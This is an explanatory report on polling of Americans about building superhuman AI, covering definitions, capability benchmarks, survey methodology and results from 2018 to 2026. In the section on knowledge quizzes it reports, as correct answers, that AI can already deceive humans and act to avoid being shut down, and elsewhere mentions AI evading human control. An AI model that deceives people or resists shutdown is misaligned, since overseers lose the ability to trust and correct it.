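# Public and Worker Attitudes Toward Building AI That Exceeds Human Abilities

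## What it means to build AI that exceeds human abilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a contract, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Several companies are trying to make AI that does nearly all such work better than any person can. People view this project both as citizens, who may or may not want anyone to build such AI, and as workers, whose skills it would replace. Pollsters measure these attitudes, unions and campaigns organize people around them, and legislators sometimes act on them. Most of the polling comes from the United States, and its results do not represent opinion worldwide.

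### Superhuman AI, expert-level AI and the looser words

*Superhuman AI* is AI that clearly outperforms the best human specialists at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every living grandmaster does not count, because it can only play chess. The definition excludes physical work, so a superhuman AI might still be unable to lift a patient or plaster a wall.

*Expert-level AI* performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks but doesn't exceed them at everything. It could draft a will about as well as a good lawyer, and a good lawyer could still check the draft. No human checker would have more expertise than a superhuman AI, and much of the worry about keeping control of such a system comes from this.

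Most people in the field say "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" rather than "AI that exceeds human abilities," but they disagree about what these older terms mean, which is a good reason to avoid them. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that argues for strict oversight, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The survey used "expert-level" and "superhuman" and gave respondents a short description of each, though such descriptions differ between pollsters.

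Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do." OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Such an adult usually cannot design a bridge or argue an appeal, so a machine could meet this definition and still fall well short of Hassabis's.

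Whether an AI system counts as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4 because it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the test batteries that psychologists use on people and scored AI systems on a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% meant AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the systems fell short because the test requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and they did very well on tasks that needed only knowledge but badly on some basic abilities, especially long-term memory.

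Some researchers would drop the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not meaningfully general, that no system with finite resources could perform well at everything, and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure. Part of that objection also applies to the definition of superhuman AI above, since nobody can list "virtually all cognitive tasks," let alone test them. This is a limited problem for the study of attitudes, because respondents need only a rough idea of what the interviewer means, and the definition is precise enough to show that no system in public use by December 2026 met it.

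"Superintelligence" is the usual term for superhuman AI in campaigns and bills, although a proposed US ban has its own definition. Used loosely, the term can mean any AI more capable than AGI, however the speaker defines AGI.

### Automation and augmentation

*Automation* means that a machine does a task or job in place of a person, while *augmentation* means that it helps a person who still does the job. A machine augments a translator's job if it writes a first draft that the translator then revises. The publisher automates that job if it prints the machine's translation without using a translator, possibly with the same software.

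The distinction between augmenting workers and replacing them is clear for a single task but less clear for a whole workforce. Suppose AI lets four translators do work that used to take ten. It has augmented the jobs of the four who remain, but the other six have lost theirs. A worker who tells a pollster that she welcomes AI as a helper is probably thinking of her own job, while her employer may be thinking of how many people to employ.

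AI can come close to professionals on separate tasks that many occupations share, such as writing, web search and administrative work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) interpret such results as evidence that AI could augment workers, but as little evidence of whether it can complete a whole project, from the client's brief to the finished product. They built a test of whole projects to measure this.

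The test consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000. An AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools) receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the human professional.

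In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model that completed 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. No other model in that table scored above 21.3%, and the company's previous model in the series had scored 17.9%. These results cover only self-contained commissions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labor or dealing with other people, and most jobs involve a good deal of one or the other.

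### How far AI had come by December 2026

In parts of mathematics, AI had surpassed what people had achieved. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, the Lean community had run the proof through several independent checkers and certified it as correct.

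By the definitions above this was augmentation, since a mathematician went on doing the job, but it was an unusual case. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes this remark and two reactions from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. Sutherland had once said that if an AI proved the hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems." After checking the proof on his own machine, he called it a human triumph and a day for celebration.

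Progress in software is easier to quantify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled professionals when an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing it. To estimate this, METR's staff pay professionals to do a set of tasks, time them, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the agents' chance of success to the time the humans needed. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing set of tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and getting harder to measure.

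A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do two days of anybody's job, and METR gives three reasons. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the person who normally does the work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

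The models did worse on tasks that require more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR had models design new tests of AI and that its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving at designing tests, though, and METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

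Together, these results show that AI systems surpass everyone at some tasks and fail at others that a competent professional handles routinely. These systems are not superhuman AI, but they are close enough, and improving fast enough, that people polled about superhuman AI are no longer answering a question about science fiction.

Companies are also trying to build AI that exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute, which opposes the race to build such systems, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta have openly declared a race to "expert-level or superhuman" AI. Those are two different goals, so the institute's claim is not evidence that all five companies have promised the more ambitious one. But OpenAI's charter committed the company to trying to build AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, years before its models could hold a conversation.

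### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about superhuman AI tend to slide between questions that have separate answers:

- **Will anyone build it?** This is a forecast, and a person can make it without liking it.
- **Would it be good?** The answer depends on what the machines would do, who would gain, and whether people could keep control of them.
- **May anyone build it?** This is about permission. Besides a plain yes, the possible answers include a *pause*, meaning a temporary halt to building more powerful AI, usually until some condition such as proof of safety is met, and a *prohibition*, meaning a ban on building a kind of AI, whether permanent or conditional.
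- **Who should decide?** The candidates include the companies, national governments, international bodies, scientists and voters.

People are likely to do many things they have no right to do, so a forecast that superhuman AI will be built doesn't make building it permissible. The most common mistake is probably to conclude that there is no point in objecting because it is coming anyway. The forecast is relevant to policy, because if a ban in one country only moved the work to another, the first country would lose a lot and achieve little. But the forecast also depends partly on what governments choose to forbid.

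Believing that superhuman AI would be beneficial is also different from believing that companies should be allowed to build it. Someone who expects it to cure diseases may still think a company has no right to risk everyone's life to build it. Others may oppose a ban even though they expect more harm than good, because of the powers a government would need to enforce it. And a person who is happy for the work to go ahead may want someone other than the companies to make that decision. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first and national government agencies a close second.

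Marta, an invented respondent, is a paralegal in Ohio. She uses AI every workday to summarize depositions, which saves her about an hour. Because she has watched it improve, she expects superhuman AI within five years. She thinks it might greatly improve medicine, but also that nobody should build it until scientists can show that people would stay in control. She would rather have an international body make that judgment than the company whose product she uses.

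Marta's daily use of AI is good evidence that she finds today's tools worth having, but poor evidence of what she would vote for. One might object that she would cancel her subscription if she really opposed where this is going, since subscriptions help fund the next model. But hers is a tiny part of the total, and her colleagues would keep theirs. She would lose an hour a day without delaying superhuman AI. She wants a rule that binds everyone, which she cannot get as a customer.

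Some people hold at least two of Marta's views. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, and 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the sample must have held both views. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 31%.

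## How poll questions about superhuman AI shape their answers

Few people have a settled opinion about superhuman AI. Poll results can change with how pollsters find respondents, what they tell them about the subject, which answers they offer and how they add up the responses. In a June 2026 poll of American voters, 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI. On the next question, only 21% chose the same ban, described in almost the same words, when it was paired with a different alternative.

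### Who is in the sample

In a *probability sample* the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, which makes it possible to calculate how far chance alone could have pushed the result. The usual measure is the margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(deff × 0.25 / n)

Here n is the number of respondents. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the highest possible variance for a yes-or-no answer, which occurs when the population is evenly split. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover the true figure in 95 out of 100 samples.

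The last term, deff, is the design effect, which comes mostly from weighting. If a poll reaches too few young people, the pollster gives each of them more weight to restore their share. That corrects the average, but the result depends more heavily on a few people and varies more from sample to sample. With a design effect of 2, a poll of 1,000 is only as precise as a simple random sample of 500. For weights alone, the design effect is n times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum. If half the respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the design effect is 1.25.

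With 2,000 people and no design effect, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000), or about 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute reported this margin for its 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, but it also weighted the sample, so the true margin must be somewhat larger. A survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,330 people and a design effect of 1.68, so its margin is 1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.25/1,330), or about 3.5 points. Leaving out the design effect would give 2.7 points.

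The formula can also be used to calculate a poll's design effect from its sample size and stated margin of error. The June 2026 poll covered 1,007 likely voters and has a stated margin of 4.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.85 and the precision of roughly 540 random respondents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) covered 1,004 likely voters but has a margin of 4.7 points, which implies a design effect of 2.3 and the precision of about 435 random respondents.

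The margins of error are much larger for subgroups. The June poll included 215 voters aged 18 to 34 and 55 Hispanic voters, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). If the design effect was the same in every group, the margins are about 9 points for the young voters and 18 points for Hispanic voters.

The margin of error depends on random selection, which many AI polls don't use. They survey an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, and weight the answers afterward to resemble the population. For such a poll, the margin of error shows how much the results would vary if the panel were a random draw from the public. It doesn't account for the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently about AI from people who don't. Someone who fills in online surveys for small payments might be unusually comfortable with technology,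 or unusually worried about losing casual work to it. Weighting by age or education can't fix this bias if panel members also differ from other people of the same age and education. A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't remove the bias.

The June poll, sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, used opt-in panels. In 2023 the institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. This is decent evidence that the results weren't peculiar to one supplier's panel, but weaker evidence that they reflect public opinion, since YouGov also recruits volunteers.

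Even a randomly selected sample may not be representative, because many of the people selected don't answer. A May 2026 Fox News poll reached 1,002 registered voters, randomly selected from a national voter file, by phone or text. Its 3-point margin of error doesn't account for any difference between these voters and those who didn't respond.

A reader poll takes answers from whoever chooses to respond, with no sampling. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports on a poll that asked the science news site's readers whether AI should go on to surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,787 who answered, 46% said we must stop AI development now because the risks are too great, 30% wanted to delay it until there are proper safeguards, 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought AI would never get that far. The usual margin-of-error formula would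 give 2.3 points for the 46%, but that figure would be meaningless because the respondents were people who read a science site, came across an article on AI as a threat and cared enough to click. The poll shows that some people hold each of these positions, but not what share of the public, or even of Live Science's readers, wants to stop AI, since readers without a strong view had little reason to vote.

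### What respondents hear first

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is useful here because its designers tested some of their own wording. The Sentience Institute, which studies moral concern for nonhumans, runs the survey in the United States. From May to July 2023, it gave a supplement on AI risk to 1,099 adults from commercial panels. The supplement's lessons about method still apply, although the answers are dated.

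Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, defined "large language models" for respondents but deliberately left "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" undefined to see how people understood the terms. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 34% of respondents in 2023 said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 24% said the same of superintelligence. In the same survey, 62.9% backed a ban on developing artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans," but some of them were presumably thinking of chatbots they had already used. The figure is evidence of unease about very capable AI, but it doesn't measure support for banning superhuman AI in the sense defined earlier.

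Even the word "AI" can make poll results hard to interpret. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* contrasts two American polls from 2025. In an Ipsos poll, 42% said that AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41% said the opposite. In a Pew Research Center poll, 50% were concerned and 10% excited. The essay attributes the difference to people having different things in mind when they hear "AI." But the questions also differed, and a person can judge a technology to be worth its costs and still be more worried than excited about it.

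Besides definitions, pollsters often supply an argument. The AIMS team asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in two ways. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity." The other gave only the critics' case, that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an academic paper on the survey, reports 69.1% support after the first version and 65.9% after the second, a difference of about three points. If the same people saw both versions, the gap may be small because they wanted to look consistent.

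An earlier American experiment, described in *Appendix C* of GovAI's 2019 report on American attitudes, found no effect from changing a term. Researchers varied whether a question referred to "AI," "robots" or both, and respondents were about equally likely to say that the technology needed careful management whichever wording they saw.

The wording of a poll can affect people's answers about AI. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that reading a positive message about AI's effects on the environment made people less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidies for adopting it. Even on immigration, which Americans have argued about for decades, Morris (2026, *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*) found 76% support for a "path to citizenship"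 for undocumented immigrants and 45% for "amnesty." To find out how much a question's wording matters, researchers have to give different versions to comparable groups and measure the difference.

### Which answers they can choose

In a *forced choice*, respondents must pick between stated alternatives, usually with "not sure" as a way out. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and results of the June poll, which included three forced choices among three policies:

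- *No regulation*: AI systems themselves face no requirements, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- *Mandatory standards*, which the question calls "regulatory guardrails": companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The measures must address extreme risks, including help with bioweapons and AI evading human control.
- *A ban*: building AI more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being," until research proves that it would be safe.

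This ban is a pause in the sense used earlier. It's also much broader than a ban on superhuman AI, because it would stop even chatbots slightly better than today's.

The institute also asked three parallel questions about new data centers in the respondent's own community.

| Winning option | Losing option | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78–8 | 14% |
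| Mandatory standards | Temporary ban | 66–21 | 13% |
| Temporary ban | No regulation | 63–17 | 19% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails | Data centers, no AI-specific rules | 73–6 | 20% |
| No new data centers | Data centers, no AI-specific rules | 57–21 | 22% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails | No new data centers | 47–38 | 15% |

The first three results fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Majorities preferred standards to both alternatives and the ban to no regulation, and the order was the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Majority choices don't always form a consistent ranking. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every individual voter is consistent.

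Only 21% of voters chose the ban over standards, as anyone whose first choice was the ban would have done. Even if every "not sure" voter on that question leaned toward the ban, the figure would be 34%. Since 63% preferred the ban to no regulation, at least 42% preferred it to no regulation but not to standards. A headline reading "63% want to ban more powerful AI" would therefore badly mislead readers about what voters want, even though it matches the result of one question.

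The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a refusal of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, but if legislators ever had to choose between this ban and nothing, the relevant result would be 63–17, not 66–21. A forced-choice question shows which of two options people prefer, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone will face that choice.

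The data-center questions show the same pattern with a smaller drop. Support for keeping new data centers out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails, though the wording of the local ban stayed the same. Opposition looks firmer here, since a ban on new data centers may be the first choice of up to 38%, compared with 21% for the ban on more powerful AI. The regulated option was also unusually generous. It included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have chosen it for the retraining rather than for any rule about AI.

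These swings of 19 and 42 points are much larger than the three-point difference the AIMS team got by changing the argument for a pause. The surveys differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the most important thing to check about an AI poll is probably which other options respondents could choose.

The institute's report on the June poll says that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached. Several of the other questions do this, with a line each for supporters and critics, but the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation do not. The description of standards mentions protection from bioweapons but no costs, while the description of no regulation mentions no benefits, such as faster progress in medicine. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had also already read about cyberattacks, nuclear attacks and losing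 control of AI. The margins are so large that standards would very likely have won anyway, but 78–8 probably overstates their lead.

### Agreement, and how pollsters count it

The same voters were also asked whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. People who want standards can accept this condition as easily as people who want a ban, so the result doesn't conflict with the 21%. Respondents also didn't have to reject a competing option in order to agree.

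Some people agree with statements almost regardless of their content, out of politeness or fatigue, or because they assume a pollster's statement must be sensible. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or *agreement bias*. The standard test is to also ask whether people agree with the opposite statement.

The AIMS survey tested two opposite versions of one statement. When respondents saw "I support government regulation that slows down AI development," 71.0% agreed. When the statement began "I oppose" instead, 36.7% agreed. If answers had been perfectly consistent, 29.0% would have agreed with the second version, 7.7 points fewer than actually did.

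If agreement bias adds the same number of points, a, to any statement, and true support is s, then s + a = 71.0 and (100 − s) + a = 36.7, which gives a bias of about 4 points and true support of about 67%. This model is crude, since some respondents may have misread one of the statements and others may support one kind of slowdown but oppose another. Still, the reversal is good evidence that a clear majority backed regulation to slow AI down in 2023, and that the 71% was a little too high.

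The AIMS team did not ask a reversed version of its question about banning smarter-than-human AI. Subtracting the same 4 points would leave 59% in support, but the bias may have been larger or smaller for that question. The AI Policy Institute had no reversed versions of its agree-or-disagree statements. One of them included the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI, followed by the question of whether Congress should address it. A few points of bias would make little difference to results of 82% to 86%, but could easily account for a 52% majority.

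Pollsters also have to decide whether to count people who have no opinion. For its agree-or-disagree items, AIMS excluded them and counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. If 15% of the sample had no opinion on the ban, for example, 62.9% support among the rest would be only 53% of the full sample. AIMS kept everyone in for its pause questions, and the AI Policy Institute kept its "not sure" voters. If the institute had excluded them, the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation would have become 79%.

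### Sponsors with a stake

Many polls on superhuman AI come from organizations that want action on it, including the Future of Life Institute. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but in its *New Polling*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, presents the results and concludes "that's why we need AI legislation now."

A sponsor can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, the alternatives and the headline number. The AI Policy Institute's headline is that required safeguards won all six of the forced choices it highlights, and the institute wrote both sides of each one. But it also published the full wording and a result unfavorable to campaigners for a ban. Readers can therefore check its interpretation against the questions, which many sponsors don't allow.

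Critics of such polls can also have a stake. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, accused the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices in an AI survey to test Democratic messages. ITIF called the result "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat" and described the survey as anti-business propaganda, which isn't neutral language. Its complaint about the questions is more useful because readers can check it themselves. Even ITIF accepted that the underlying anxieties were real.

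The support for regulation in advocates' polls is unlikely to be just a product of one-sided questions. In mid-2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults about five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals. None of the proposals was a ban on superhuman AI, so the survey doesn't measure support for a ban.

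### Opinions that people form on the spot

People who have never thought about superhuman AI will usually still answer a question about it. To check for this, the AIMS team asked whether respondents had heard of "Talos Systems," "Amari" and a "singular classifier," which were decoys mixed in with real names such as DeepMind. Anyone who claims to know a decoy is guessing or being agreeable, so the rate of such claims shows how far to trust the other answers. The team also excluded respondents who missed an instruction hidden in a long question, while the AI Policy Institute kept inattentive respondents but gave them less weight.

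An opinion formed on the spot can still be genuine. A person who hears about a machine that might escape human control, and says that nobody should build it yet, may be applying a view about dangerous products that she has held all her life. She probably hasn't weighed that view against a possible cure for her father's illness, or against the risk that another country builds the machine first. Her answer is a fair guide to her first reaction, but it doesn't reliably predict what she would say after a year of campaigning by both sides.

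### Checks for reading a poll

- Find out how people got into the sample. If they volunteered, the stated margin of error leaves out the most worrying kind of error.
- Put n into the formula with a design effect of 1. If the stated margin is no larger than the result, the pollster has ignored the effect of weighting. Do the same for any subgroup in the headline.
- Read the exact question, including any definition or argument before it, and see whether it concerns superhuman AI, any AI more powerful than today's, or just "AI."
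- Look at what the winning option beat, and whether a popular middle course was missing.
- Check whether the percentages leave out people who were not sure.
- For an agree-or-disagree statement, look for a reversed version. Without one, don't make much of a narrow majority.
- See who paid, and whether they published every question or only the ones in the press release.

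## What the public says about whether to build superhuman AI

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that most did not want anyone to build superhuman AI under present conditions. About half of these objectors would accept it once scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and the rest would never accept it. Polls of Americans in the autumn of 2026 also found widespread alarm, but their estimates of how many people want AI development to stop differ widely.

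### The public in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and published the results in January 2019. They asked about a machine that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, which GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* treats as roughly human-level AI. This is a much lower bar than superhuman AI, because the median person can't fly a plane or set a broken leg.

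Opinion was almost evenly divided, with 31% supporting the development of such machines (only 8% strongly), 27% opposing it, 29% neutral and 12% saying they didn't know. People were more pessimistic about the consequences, with 34% expecting the machines to harm humanity, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly extinction. Only 5% expected an extremely good result.

People who expected good results from superhuman AI mostly supported developing it, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.69. Statistically, expectations about the outcome account for about half of the variation in support (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Some of the rest must be noise, but some may reflect reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a belief that nobody has the right to build superhuman AI.

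The 12% is a share of people, so it is not comparable to the 9% from an earlier survey, which was the average probability AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. A respondent who expected the machines to be good on balance could also have put the chance of extinction at 9%.

### What respondents read in 2025

Bryson Gillette ran the Future of Life Institute survey online from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and reached people by text message and through a panel. The firm says it selected all respondents at random, but if the panel was opt-in, its members may not represent the public.

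Respondents first read a description of expert-level AI and rated reasons for and against building it. They then read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition very close to the one in this report. The examples included scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, the design of better AI, and planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations" in business or war. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

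This account is fairly balanced, and much better than leaving "superintelligence" undefined. But it also told respondents that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, without mentioning that others disagree. Respondents had also already rated a list of dangers from expert-level AI. The answers therefore show what people think after a few minutes with the main arguments rather than their first reaction, which would probably be less useful.

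The next step was to rate reasons for and against building superhuman AI:

| Reason to build it | Called it a good reason | Reason not to build it | Called it a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Creating abundance and ending scarcity | 66% | Possible extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
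| Ending disease, aging and death | 58% | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and colonizing space | 56% | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of society and values | 61% |

At least 33% of people must have seen good reasons on both sides, since 67% found the scientific benefits a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% found loss of control a good reason not to.

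Respondents found the benefits of superhuman AI less appealing than those of expert-level AI, but their ratings of the risks barely changed. While 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, only 58% said ending "disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Some of that drop probably comes from people who would like a cure for cancer but don't want to live forever. Ratings of the risks ranged from 59% to 64% for expert-level AI and from 61% to 66% for superhuman AI, even though the list for superhuman AI included human extinction.

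Oddly, 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Some presumably don't believe the warnings. But the scale ran from "very good" to "very bad," so a hurried respondent who thinks extinction would be very bad could easily have ticked "very bad" by mistake. If many did, the 66% figure is too low.

### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

When asked for their overall position on superhuman AI, 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% would allow it only after scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. These two groups make up the 64% in the institute's headline. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead, including 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible" and the rest who favored normal business processes. Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

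The headline is accurate, but someone with the opposite sympathies could write a different one from the same answers. Half of the public would accept superhuman AI if scientists agreed it was safe (the 34% plus the 16% who would go ahead anyway), while 30% would still refuse. Campaigners could cite the survey as showing 30% support for a permanent ban or 64% support for a pause.

As long as nobody can show that superhuman AI is safe, the two groups want the same thing. They would disagree once a company announced that it had made such AI safe, and much would then depend on who checked the claim. Companies ranked fourth when respondents chose who should decide on superhuman AI, behind groups that included scientific organizations and national regulators. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Some people who answered "not until it is safe" may not accept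 any proof of safety.

Opposition to expert-level AI was weaker and more conditional, with 17% saying never and 40% saying not until it is safe. For AI that exceeds everyone, the share saying "never" was 13 points higher and the share attaching a condition was 6 points lower. The higher level of ability seems to matter mainly because it turns some people permanently against building the AI.

The survey also asked people to rate several policies separately. 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Those answers are consistent only if these people wanted the pause first and slow development afterward, or if they approved of anything that sounded cautious. Neither explanation implies support for a permanent ban.

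### Knowledge and claimed expertise

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Those who scored higher were more likely to oppose building superhuman AI now. Opposition was 72% among those who got at least 12 right (24% of respondents), 64% among the middle group, and 49% among those who got seven or fewer right (15% of respondents). High scorers were more likely than low scorers to see abundance as a good reason to build it (71% to 54%) and extinction as a good reason not to (79% to 48%), with a wider gap on extinction.

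People who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were more likely to support unrestricted development than those who scored high on the quiz. Support was 46% among these self-described experts, 39% among daily AI users and 52% among people working in AI. It was also 39% among low scorers, so the self-described experts were closer to the low scorers on this question than to the high scorers.

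The finding that 52% of AI workers supported unrestricted development calls for some caution. Even if the sample included 100 of these workers, the margin of error would be about 10 points. More of them also supported heavy regulation than any other approach, so at least 4% must have supported both heavily regulated and unrestricted development.

The quiz results do not show that learning about AI makes people afraid of it. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Both are reasons to worry, so the quiz partly measured awareness of AI's dangers rather than general understanding of AI. High scorers were also older (47% were 55 or over), and older people were more cautious anyway.

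Far more people approve of unrestricted development when they can rate it alongside other approaches than pick "as quickly as possible" as their one position. Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, and the 39% of them who approved of unrestricted development are about 6% of all respondents, which already exceeds the institute's 5%.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Several pollsters asked about AI within weeks of these events.

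The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, does not account for any design effect.

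Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In July, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random landline and cell phone numbers. If it did the same in September, its September result is better evidence about the whole public than an online panel provides.

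Concern about extinction is much more common than the belief that it is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 73% who are concerned can include people who think extinction unlikely, since a person can reasonably be concerned about a 5% chance. But a headline that says three-quarters of Americans "fear extinction" wrongly suggests that most of them expect it.

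In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. This matches the 2025 ratings, in which people considered concentrated power about as strong a reason against superhuman AI as extinction. Proving that a superhuman AI would always obey its owner would therefore address only part of the public's objection, and might make it worse for people worried about the owner.

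In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that leaders who warned about AI killing humanity meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

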